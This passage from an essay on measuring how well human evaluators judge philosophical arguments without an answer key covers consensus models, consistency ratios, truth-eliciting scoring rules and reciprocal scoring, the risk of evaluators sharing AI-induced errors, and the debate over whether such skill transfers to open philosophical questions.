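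Schwitzgebel's argument is about how to read when time is short, and a test has a different purpose. If most of the better arguments in a test came from people, an evaluator who knew the sources could score well by always choosing the human one. Blinding prevents that, but a blind score may underestimate someone who uses authorship sensibly in ordinary reading, such as a journal editor deciding which submissions to send to referees. This underestimate is small for a person whose job is to review an AI's arguments, because she already knows that the AI wrote all of them and can't use authorship to tell the good ones from the bad.

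## Scoring evaluators when no answer key exists

A developer may want to know which of its reviewers to trust on arguments that no panel has rated and that contain no planted flaw. The only evidence is then the reviewers' own answers. These are useful because people who understand an argument tend to agree about it, judge it the same way when they see it again, and have some idea of what others will miss. But people can also agree on a mistake, repeat it and expect others to make it.

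### Inferring the key from agreement

Anthropologists also lack an answer key when they interview people about an unfamiliar culture, and they don't know whose answers to trust. Romney, Weller and Batchelder, in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), showed how to estimate both the right answers and each person's knowledge from how often people agree. If several people answer questions about tennis, those who know the game will mostly give the same answers, while those who don't will guess and agree only by chance.

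Under the model, an evaluator answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a critique succeeds, knows the answer to some share of the items, called her competence, and guesses at random on the rest. With a competence of 0.8, she knows 80 per cent of the answers and guesses half of the others correctly, so she is right 90 per cent of the time.

Two evaluators always agree when both know the answer, which happens on a share of items equal to the product of their competences. On every other item at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time:

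match rate = product + (1 − product) / 2

Rearranging this gives

2 × match rate − 1 = one evaluator's competence × the other's competence

The two competences can't be worked out from a single match rate, because many pairs of numbers have the same product. Three evaluators are enough, since they provide three match rates for three unknowns. Suppose Lena, Milo and Nora judge the same critiques.

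| Pair | Match rate | 2 × match rate − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lena and Milo | 74% | 0.48 |
| Lena and Nora | 70% | 0.40 |
| Milo and Nora | 65% | 0.30 |

The tester finds Lena's competence by multiplying the two products that include her and dividing by the one that doesn't. This gives her competence squared: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for Milo and 0.5 for Nora.

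The tester can then infer the key by giving more weight to better evaluators. Suppose Lena says that a critique fails, and Milo and Nora say that it succeeds. The odds that each is right are 9 to 1 for Lena, 4 to 1 for Milo and 3 to 1 for Nora. Multiplying Milo's and Nora's odds gives 12 to 1 that the critique succeeds, against Lena's 9 to 1 that it fails. If success and failure were equally likely to begin with, the critique has a 12 in 21, or 57 per cent, chance of succeeding.

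Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Estimates of competence from agreement among the students alone correlated at 0.93 with estimates from the real answers, and the inferred key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. Even with four students, two of them weak, the key was right on 37. In two multiple-choice exams, taken by 60 and 35 students, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

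When the method used all 41 students' answers, its only mistake was on a question about the film *Spartacus*. Most students believed the star was Burton rather than Kirk Douglas, so the inferred key was wrong and counted against those who knew the correct answer. Critique 1 could have the same effect in a philosophy test if it misled most evaluators.

### What the agreement model assumes

The model assumes that each item has one right answer for everybody, that evaluators judge independently, and that each evaluator is equally competent on every item. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that items of unequal difficulty do little harm. But the method is sensitive to people who believe a wrong answer rather than guess, which would include philosophers who misread premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument.

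The formula also assumes that people who guess are equally likely to choose either answer. Suppose two evaluators understand nothing and each reject 90 per cent of the critiques at random. They will both reject 81 per cent and both accept 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent. If the tester uses the formula and assumes that they are equally competent, each will get a competence of 0.8 because both reject most critiques. Romney and colleagues suggest measuring agreement by covariance instead, which depends on whether two people tend to reject the same items. The covariance between these two evaluators would be about zero.

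With more than three evaluators, the tester can check whether one set of competences fits all the match rates. The 41 students formed 820 pairs, so 41 numbers had to account for 820 match rates. Romney and colleagues used factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying quantities are needed to explain a table of correlations. If the model holds, one factor should be much larger than the rest, and everyone should have a positive value on it.

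Romney and colleagues applied this check to interviews in Guatemala about 27 diseases. When people said which diseases were contagious, the largest factor explained 69 per cent of the variation and the next explained 8 per cent. When people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the largest factor. The researchers concluded that these people had no shared set of beliefs about hot and cold medicines, so there was no key to infer.

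Judgments of philosophy might also fail the check. Romney and colleagues think the assumptions probably don't hold if the average correlation between people is much below 0.3. Referees' agreement is often around that level or lower, so a tester should run a pilot first.

### When two evaluators rely on the same AI

Now suppose that Lena and Milo read the same AI summary of each critique before judging it. They adopt many of its verdicts and match 95 per cent of the time. Nora works alone and matches each of them as often as before. The table shows the formula's results for this case and for a milder one in which Lena and Milo match 80 per cent of the time.

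| Lena and Milo's match rate | Lena's competence | Milo's competence | Nora's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% (independent) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Lena can't know 110 per cent of the answers, so she and Milo must agree more often than their knowledge could explain. Even if Lena knew every answer, she and Milo would match on only 87.5 per cent of items, because her 70 per cent match with Nora would put Nora's competence at 0.4, and Milo's 65 per cent match with Nora would then put his at 0.75. Any higher match rate between Lena and Milo must have some other cause, such as the AI.

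If Lena and Milo match less than 87.5 per cent of the time, all the estimates are possible values, so the tester has no warning. In the milder case, the estimates look ordinary but give too little credit to Nora, the only independent evaluator, and too much to the other two. The inferred key can also change. On the critique that only Lena rejected, her vote now outweighs Milo's and Nora's combined, and the estimated chance that the critique fails rises from 43 to 57 per cent.

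A fourth evaluator can reveal the problem. Suppose Otto works alone and has a competence of 0.7, so he matches Lena 78 per cent of the time and Nora 67.5 per cent. The tester calculates Lena's competence as 0.80 using Nora and Otto, but as 0.89 using Milo and Nora. The two figures should be the same. But with only 100 items, a match rate near 74 per cent has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, so a discrepancy of this size could easily be due to chance.

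### Graded ratings and rival schools

*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) extended the approach to ratings on a scale, such as Cooper and colleagues' scores from 0 to 1. In this model, each evaluator perceives an item's consensus value with some error, which is smaller for more competent evaluators and easier items. Her rating also depends on whether she tends to rate high or low and how much of the scale she uses. The model estimates these habits separately from competence, so a harsh evaluator isn't rated incompetent just for being harsh.

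The extended model also allows for several schools of opinion, each with its own consensus. The correlation between two members of one school is the product of their correlations with that school's consensus. For members of different schools, the tester also multiplies by the correlation between the two consensuses. If everyone has a correlation of 0.8 with their own school's consensus and the two consensuses have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation will be 0.64 for pairs within a school and 0.32 for pairs from different schools. A gap like this produces a second large factor.

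A tester could use this model to stop consequentialists from losing marks for disagreeing with the majority about promises. But the model could also group evaluators who consult the same chatbot as if they were a philosophical school, and it can't identify which school is right. Anders and colleagues say they aim to find each group's consensus, not the truth. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Oravecz, Anders and Batchelder, 2013) added a way to include information about the people and the items. A tester could therefore record which AI each evaluator used and check whether it predicts their estimated competence.

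A simpler method for graded ratings scores each reviewer by how close her ratings come to the average of the other reviewers' ratings, then gives more weight to the reviewers who come closest. Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, using data from a neuroscience conference at which 589 reviewers rated 527 abstracts. Two reviewers' ratings of the same abstract correlated at only 0.16. On abstracts left out of the scoring, the weighted ratings predicted the overall average with a mean squared error of 0.046, compared with 0.055 for a simple mean.

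Zahorodnii and colleagues also found almost no relation between how highly the community rated people's abstracts and how well those people reviewed. The law professors' study found that better writers judged much like the others. But the conference study measured good reviewing only by closeness to the community's average, so a reviewer who noticed a fault everyone else missed would have scored worse.

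### Scoring consistency

The tester can check whether each evaluator agrees with her own earlier judgments, which doesn't require comparing evaluators with one another. Experts often contradict themselves, and *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* lists evidence of this from medicine, forensics, finance, weather forecasting and other fields.

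Consistency isn't enough, because someone who gives every critique 0.5 is perfectly consistent. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed dividing discrimination by inconsistency:

ratio = variation between different items / variation between repeated ratings of the same item

An evaluator gets a high ratio if she gives different items different ratings but rates the same item similarly each time. Suppose Petra and Quinn each rate three critiques twice, and specialists think the first critique is strong, the second middling and the third weak.

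| Evaluator | Strong critique | Middling critique | Weak critique | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1 | 9 |
| Quinn | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.85 | 36 |

Petra's average ratings are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their variance is 0.09, which the tester doubles to 0.18 because each average combines two ratings. Dividing 0.18 by 0.02, the variance between her repeated ratings, gives a ratio of 9. Quinn puts the critiques in exactly the wrong order, yet his ratio is four times as high because his averages are just as far apart as Petra's and his repeated ratings are closer together.

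Someone who rated critiques by counting their words would score even higher. He would give each critique the same rating every time, so his inconsistency would be zero and his ratio infinite. Larrick and Feiler make the same point in *Expertise in Decision Making* about an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behaviour, although the predictions have no connection with reality.

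The ratio tracks skill on some tasks. When twelve experienced golfers putted at targets, their ratios, calculated only from how far the ball travelled, ranked them in roughly the same order as their accuracy did (a correlation of 0.68). But golfers usually know which target is farther away. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions. In the first of two studies, the groups' ratios did not differ significantly. The geography students may have applied a simple rule about bad weather as consistently as the pilots applied their experience.

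A low ratio is therefore more informative than a high one. If an evaluator rates the same critique 0.2 one week and 0.8 the next, at least one of those ratings must be badly wrong. The test works only if she doesn't remember her earlier rating, and philosophical examples are easy to remember. The tester can change the names and details before repeating a critique, provided that specialists agree the new version is equally strong. To compare evaluators' ratios, the tester must also have them rate the same items, since anyone will get a higher ratio on a set that ranges from excellent to terrible.

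### Rewarding honest answers

Evaluators who want a high score, for instance to win a prize or a job, may give the answer they expect to score well instead of their own judgment. Paying them for matching one another makes this worse. In an example from *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), two people earn a reward if they give a picture the same label. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx is better off writing only "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

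An evaluator who finds a subtle flaw is in the same position. Suppose everyone knows that 10 per cent of the arguments are flawed and that each evaluator judges 80 per cent of them correctly. If she thinks an argument is flawed, the chance that it is flawed is 31 per cent, and the chance that a colleague will call it flawed is 38 per cent. If she is paid to match the colleague, she is more likely to be paid if she calls it sound.

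Peer prediction removes this incentive by treating each person's answer as a forecast of a colleague's answer. With the same figures, the tester converts "flawed" into a forecast that the colleague has a 38 per cent chance of saying "flawed", and "sound" into a forecast of 22 per cent. The evaluator receives the Brier score of that forecast, where lower is better. Because she believes the chance is 38 per cent, her expected score is 0.237 if she answers honestly and 0.265 if she doesn't.

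The tester has to know the 10 and 80 per cent figures in advance, which is unlikely in philosophy. Evaluators can also cheat together. If they all call every argument sound, each scores 0.047, much better than if they were honest.

In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the tester to know such figures. In his Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict what share of the group will give each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and also for their own answer:

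points for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of evaluators say that a critique fails, but the average prediction was 20 per cent. Those evaluators each score ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41. The other 70 per cent say that it succeeds, but the average prediction for that answer was 80 per cent, so they each score ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13.

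This method rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An evaluator who thinks a critique fails will then expect more people to share that opinion than an evaluator who thinks it succeeds would. She will expect the group to underestimate how common her opinion is, so her honest answer should earn her the most points. The argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have noticed.

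*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a test that used lists of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist, so the researchers knew that any claim to recognise those was false. The scoring heavily penalised people who made such claims, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But people already know whether they recognise a name, whereas an evaluator who believes that Critique 1 succeeds can answer honestly and still be wrong.

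Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and concluded that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. The main obstacle is complexity, because a reward can't encourage honesty if people don't understand how their answers affect it. A tester who trusts evaluators to answer honestly can still use these methods to calculate scores afterwards, but the theory gives no reason to think the scores measure skill at judging arguments.

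### Using predictions to find accurate answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used people's predictions of each other's answers to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. They choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, and they expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, many of whom probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outvoted. Both groups therefore predicted many yes votes, but the actual share of yes votes was lower than the average prediction. This made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

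To see why the rule works, suppose people know that 90 per cent would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 per cent would if it weren't, but they don't know which is the case. They will predict a yes vote of between 60 and 90 per cent. If 60 per cent actually vote yes, "yes" wins but gets a smaller share than predicted.

The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions with known answers, and it made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent on questions about state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge. The rule also helped when people had to guess the prices of artworks. Few artworks are expensive, so people were reluctant to choose a high price. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals priced it that high only 10 per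 cent of the time. Evaluators who know that most arguments in a test are sound could likewise be reluctant to call one flawed.

*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, points out that the rule could apply to moral questions because it doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later. The post also says that people who choose surprisingly popular answers count as better informed. A tester could therefore score evaluators by how often they choose such answers.

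The PhilPapers results show why this would be risky. Most philosophers preferred physicalism to its rivals, but the majority was smaller than their colleagues had predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer is that physicalism is false. That is a poor reason to reject physicalism, because the rule works only if people have a good idea of how many philosophers would accept physicalism if it were true and how many would if it were false. Prelec and colleagues warn that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

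Reciprocal scoring uses only predictions. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters into separate groups and scoring each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get near the truth, their best strategy is to work hard and report their own best estimates.

They tested the idea on questions about COVID-19, the weather and the stock market that could be answered a few weeks later. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three incentives. The main measure compares each person's median forecasts with the outcomes, and the second uses their whole range of forecasts. Lower values are better on both.

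| What could earn a prize | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by the Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to a panel of expert forecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (winners drawn at random) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcome. But the panel consisted of "superforecasters", people with records of unusual accuracy, and nobody has a comparable record on open philosophical questions. Lehmann notes that participants may have assumed the panel would be close to the truth, and that the experiment didn't test two ordinary groups predicting each other.

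Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters could all settle on an easy answer, such as zero, and be rewarded for agreeing. Forecasters could also withhold information that the other group is unlikely to have. Karger and colleagues address this by using large groups. If each member of a 50-person group has a 10 per cent chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. In a group of ten philosophers it would be 35 per cent, so an evaluator who had found a subtle flaw might still score better by ignoring it.

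*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for questions such as how insightful an explanation is, which is close to judging an argument. A forecasting tournament on existential risk, in which participants also predicted one another's forecasts, offers some evidence of what such scores would measure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent.

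The paper suggests that the best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better, but they may just have had more typical views. A tester can't tell which from the scores.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) reports a more encouraging result from a contest in which over 1,000 people forecast more than 100 geopolitical events. Scores calculated without using the outcomes came close to the forecasters' true Brier scores. But political forecasters get regular feedback from events, so their collective opinion is probably a better guide to the truth than that of philosophers.

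### Errors that everyone shares

When Lena and Milo relied heavily on an AI, the agreement model produced a warning because Nora did not do the same. Suppose instead that all three adopt the AI's verdicts without checking them for the same 40 per cent of items, and judge the rest as before. Their match rates rise to 84, 82 and 79 per cent, and their estimated competences to 0.87, 0.79 and 0.73. The table shows how often they are right if all the adopted verdicts were right, and if all were wrong.

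| Evaluator | Right according to the model | Really right if the AI was right | Really right if the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 94% | 94% | 54% |
| Milo | 89% | 88% | 48% |
| Nora | 87% | 85% | 45% |

The evaluators agree equally often in both cases, so the tester can't tell the cases apart. A fourth evaluator who used the AI in the same way would hardly help. If Otto were that evaluator, the tester would calculate Lena's competence as 0.87 or 0.88 from any two of her colleagues.

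The other methods have the same weakness. An evaluator who looks up the AI's verdict each time will be very consistent, and two groups that use the same AI will predict each other well. The surprisingly popular rule can even favour the AI's mistake. Suppose 80 per cent of evaluators accept Critique 1 because an AI wrongly praised it, but they think their AI use is unusual and predict that only 60 per cent will accept it. The rule then selects acceptance as the correct answer because it is more common than the evaluators predicted.

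Evaluators can share errors from sources other than an AI. For example, they may all prefer longer critiques, or have learned the same bad objection from the same teachers.

To detect errors that evaluators pick up from a particular AI, testers can show its verdicts to only a random half of the evaluators, as with the panels that settle forecasts. Testers can then send specialists the items on which the two halves differ. Showing each half a different AI's verdicts would be a weaker check, because different AIs tend to make the same criticisms. To detect errors that come from a shared education, testers need evaluators who were educated differently.

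| Method | What the tester needs | What earns a high score | Error that can go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement model | At least three evaluators who judge the same items independently | Agreeing with other competent evaluators | A mistake that most evaluators share |
| Consistency ratio | Several items, each rated more than once | Rating different items differently and the same item alike | A wrong standard that someone applies consistently |
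| Peer prediction | Prior knowledge of how often arguments are flawed and evaluators are right | An answer that helps predict a colleague's answer | An honest mistake, or a pact to give the same answer |
| Bayesian truth serum | A large group's answers and predictions | An answer that is more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions | An honest mistake |
| Surprisingly popular answer | A group's answers and predictions | Choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted | A mistake that is more common than people expect |
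| Reciprocal scoring | Two separate groups, preferably with good records | Predicting the other group's median | A mistake that both groups make |

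## Combining the tests, and whether scores carry over to open questions

An evaluator can do well on any one of the tests without being a good judge of arguments. She might memorise common fallacies, copy the AI, or learn what most philosophers believe. Each trick helps on only some of the tests, so a tester learns more by giving all four tests to the same people.

### One protocol with all four tests

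Suppose a tester recruits 120 evaluators: 30 philosophers who specialise outside the test's topics, 30 philosophy students, 30 employees of AI developers and 30 lay raters. Half the items are about ethics and half about philosophy of mind. Each evaluator works five hours a week for six weeks, and spends two of those 30 hours on short control tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge of philosophers' opinions. The table shows how the other 28 hours are divided.

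| Test, in order | What each evaluator judges | Evaluator's hours | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded ranking | 50 pairs of arguments, with 20 of them repeated a week later | 6 | 92 |
| Comparison with a panel | 30 pairs of critiques alone, then 30 with AI help | 10 | 213 |
| Forecasts of a panel's later verdict | 40 arguments | 4 | 107 |
| Planted flaws | 40 flawed and 40 intact arguments | 8 | 232 |

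The ranking comes first and the planted flaws last, because people who have been looking for flaws may read everything afterwards with suspicion. Forecasts follow the panel comparison so that evaluators don't get into the habit of choosing whatever they expect specialists to like. Everyone judges the unaided critiques before the aided ones, because people can't unlearn what they pick up from the AI. With this fixed order, some of the improvement with AI help will come from practice. That would spoil a comparison between kinds of help, but it matters less when comparing people who all had the same help.

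The expert hours are rough estimates. They allow ten minutes to rate a critique, about the average for Cooper and colleagues' short items.

- For the ranking, philosophers spend an hour writing each of 50 human arguments and 20 minutes degrading each of 50 AI arguments. Three specialists then check each degraded version.
- For the panel comparison, eight specialists rate both critiques in each of 80 pairs, and the tester keeps 60 pairs after removing ties and unclear items.
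- For the forecasts, another eight specialists spend ten minutes reading each argument and ten discussing it.
- For the planted flaws, a philosopher spends half an hour on each of 120 drafts and three specialists check them, on the assumption that a third will fail. Marking the evaluators' explanations takes another 112 hours, at two minutes each, if they catch 70 per cent of the flaws.

The total is about 640 hours. The 30 philosophers who take the tests give another 900 hours, so they may be harder to find than the panels.

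### How precise the scores are

An evaluator's hit rate would vary by luck if she took the test again with different arguments of the same kind. The usual 95 per cent margin of error, for a hit rate p on n flawed arguments, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an evaluator flags 70 per cent of 40 flawed arguments, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so her long-run hit rate could plausibly be between 56 and 84 per cent. The last column of the table gives the margin on d′ for someone who also flags 30 per cent of an equal number of intact arguments, and so has a d′ of 1.05.

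| Flawed arguments | Margin on a 70% hit rate | Margin on a d′ of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 0.82 |
| 40 | 14 points | 0.58 |
| 80 | 10 points | 0.41 |
| 160 | 7 points | 0.29 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many arguments. Ben and Ana, whose d′ scores were 1.05 and 0.76, would each have to judge about 370 flawed and 370 intact arguments before the tester could be reasonably confident that Ben was better. At six minutes per argument, this would take each of them 74 hours.

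The protocol is better at comparing groups than individuals. If evaluators' true d′ scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.3 between the averages of two groups of 30. The tester can also identify individuals who are very good or very bad, but can't rank the people in the middle. She also can't tell with much confidence whether one person is better at ethics than at philosophy of mind, because each topic has only 20 flawed arguments.

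### Reading the correlations between tests

If the tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the others. But scores can also correlate because two tests share a format. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how to tell these explanations apart by measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods.

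One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The courtesy ratings apparently reflected classmates' overall opinion of a child more than the child's courtesy.

For evaluators, the traits could be discrimination and average confidence, since all four tests can ask people how sure they are. Here are invented correlations for two of the tests. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how strongly each score would correlate with the same person's score on a second set of similar items.

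| | Discrimination, flaws | Confidence, flaws | Discrimination, panel | Confidence, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, flaws | (0.70) | | | |
| Confidence, flaws | 0.20 | (0.90) | | |
| Discrimination, panel | 0.45 | 0.10 | (0.60) | |
| Confidence, panel | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | (0.90) |

Discrimination on the two tests correlates at 0.45. This correlation should be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between discrimination on one test and confidence on the other, which are both 0.10. Ideally it also exceeds the correlations between discrimination and confidence within a single test, here 0.20 and 0.25, but Campbell and Fiske found that real tests often fail this last requirement. With three or more traits, the tester would also check that the traits are related in the same pattern whichever tests measure them.

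Unreliability limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.70 × 0.60), or about 0.65, even if both tests measure the same ability. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.65 gives an estimate of about 0.69 for the correlation between the abilities. Marsh and colleagues (2026) have extended Campbell and Fiske's method to use correlations adjusted in this general way.

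The methods also need to be as independent as possible. If the same eight specialists settled both the panel comparison and the forecasts, an evaluator who happened to share their tastes would do well on both, so the protocol uses different specialists for each.

The correlations between tests also depend on who takes them. Campbell and Fiske warn that a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, so the tests could look unrelated among 30 philosophers who are all good judges. Conversely, if philosophers beat lay raters on every test, the tests will correlate across all 120 people even if they are unrelated within each group. The tester can check for this by subtracting each group's average from its members' scores and recalculating the correlations. One group alone gives too imprecise an estimate to rely on. With 30 people, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11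 to 0.70, compared with 0.29 to 0.58 for 120 people.

#### Controls for reasoning, reading and knowledge of opinions

Campbell and Fiske also hold that a test can fail by correlating too well with a test of something else. Their example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with the matching parts of a test of mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. These results gave little evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

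A test of philosophical judgment could turn out the same way, so it needs the control tests. Logic puzzles measure general reasoning, and questions about difficult descriptive prose measure reading. Asking evaluators to predict how philosophers answered survey questions measures knowledge of the profession's opinions.

Suppose the planted-flaw and panel scores correlate at 0.45, and each correlates at 0.50 with the logic puzzles. The correlation that remains among people with equal puzzle scores is

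(0.45 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.27

The two tests still share something besides general reasoning. But if each had correlated with the puzzles at 0.65, the remainder would be only 0.05, and the tester could have saved hundreds of expert hours by using the puzzles alone.

General reasoning is presumably part of judging arguments well, so a large drop in correlation after controlling for it means that the scores add little to a general reasoning test, which is easier to run, not that they are wrong. But an evaluator can know a lot about philosophers' opinions without understanding any of the arguments. If controlling for that knowledge removes most of the correlation between the panel and forecast scores, those two tests are probably measuring familiarity with philosophers' opinions.

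### Evaluators with uneven scores

Some people will do well on one test and badly on the other by luck. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60, the tester should take a gap between someone's two scores seriously only if it is at least 1.6 standard deviations. Even with that threshold, about six of the 120 evaluators would show such a gap if everyone were really equally good at both tests.

Suppose Rosa has a d′ of 2.1 on planted flaws but agrees with the panel on only 55 per cent of the unaided pairs. She may be good at spotting bad inferences but poor at judging how much an objection damages a position. The panel may also share a taste that she lacks. To investigate, the tester can check whether her disagreements cluster on items that rely on an intuition, and show her written reasons to specialists outside the panel without naming her. If they find her reasons weak, a developer could still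 use her to check individual steps in an AI's argument, but shouldn't ask her which of two objections is more serious.

Sami agrees with the panel on 80 per cent of the unaided pairs, but makes the same choice on only 11 of his 20 repeated pairs (55 per cent). These results are hard to reconcile. If he has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with the panel on every pair, he should choose its preferred argument both times on 64 per cent of repeats and the other argument both times on 4 per cent, so his choices should match on 68 per cent. If his chance varies between pairs, they should match more often. A strong preference for whichever argument comes first could lower the figure only to 60 per cent.

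Sami may have been unlucky, since 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 22 points. The repeated pairs may also be harder than the panel's. More worryingly, he may have consulted a chatbot when he was supposed to be working alone. The tester should give him more repeats under supervision. If he really is inconsistent, averaging several judgments he makes on different days would make them more useful.

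Tara forecasts the panel's verdicts well but has a d′ of only 0.3 on planted flaws. Like Hana, she may mostly know what philosophers tend to think. But if reading the arguments improved her forecasts, as it did Ivan's, she may instead sense an argument's overall quality without being able to find its faults. Either way, she could help a developer predict how philosophers will receive an argument, but she would be a poor choice to approve one that no specialist will read.

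When two tests hardly correlate across the whole sample, the problem lies with the tests, not with Rosa, Sami or Tara. Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations: neither test measures the ability, only one does, or there is no single ability to measure. In the last case, the tester should report the scores separately instead of averaging them.

### The case for transfer

Even if scores are consistent across all four tests, there is serious doubt about whether they carry over to questions whose answers nobody can confirm, such as which theory of consciousness is true. People who are good at finding planted flaws, which testers can confirm, may be bad at these open questions.

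The case for transfer is that good habits of reasoning work on many subjects, and people can learn them wherever they get feedback. Carl Shulman's plan to choose AI systems for philosophy by their record on checkable questions relies on this idea. An evaluator who learned from planted flaws to notice when a word changes meaning could likewise do so in an argument about free will.

Bentham's Bulldog points out that people do philosophy with a general ability to reason, which evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, not because it produced correct philosophical beliefs. He admits that reasoning well may not be enough if the right answer depends on starting with the right intuitions.

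*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, skill in evaluating scientific arguments should be quite good evidence of skill in evaluating philosophical ones. The post tentatively concludes that Williamson is less likely to be right than Wei Dai, whose opposing view it also discusses.

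Testers could also use philosophical questions whose answers they are confident about, even though nobody can verify them. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay on Forethought's site suggested adding such questions to Shulman's plan. One of the essay's examples of something philosophers plausibly know is that average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize average happiness, is false. A tester could ask evaluators to judge new arguments for that view.

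Another commenter objected that this avoids the question of which philosophical method should determine the right answers. The objection is strong because, if a test were built on answers people are confident in today, anyone who rightly doubted those answers would score lower. Philosophers also know the standard objections to average utilitarianism, so they could reject a new argument for it from memory.

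### Wei Dai's case against it

Wei Dai doubts transfer to open questions because people understand so little about how philosophy works. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. He compares it to a computer that may keep revising its answer. The computer has solved the problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is the final one. Philosophers likewise can't tell whether the next argument will overturn their conclusion.

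Dai makes a similar point in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024). Image generators were once notorious for drawing hands with too many fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers quickly learned whether their fixes worked. But he argues that it isn't easy to recognise how well someone is solving a philosophical problem. A commenter replied that people should easily notice if an AI is bad at philosophy. Journal reviewers miss most planted errors in their own field, which gives some reason to doubt this.

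In reply to the post on Williamson, Dai noted that mathematics has formal logic and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule for making predictions that favours simpler explanations. Both are imperfect accounts of their subjects, but philosophy has nothing close to either. He asked why, if philosophy were just another science, we would understand its methods so much less well.

Dai has also pointed to formal solutions to philosophical problems, for example in decision theory, that looked good at first but turned out to be flawed on longer examination. This is a particular problem for the tests described here, because a panel that discussed such a proposal for ten minutes might well have approved it, and an evaluator who sensed the flaw would then have lost marks. One reply is that a flawed theory can still be useful within limits, as Newton's physics is. Dai answers that we can't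 say exactly where the limits of these philosophical theories lie.

He also warns that there may be classes of philosophical problems that nobody tests for because nobody has thought of them yet. He was concerned with AI models of philosophical reasoning, but human evaluators could fail on such problems too. He distinguishes evaluating arguments from proposing new ones and from gradually changing one's standards in response to past arguments. All four tests measure only evaluation, and only over six weeks, so they can't show whether someone would improve her standards over years of argument.

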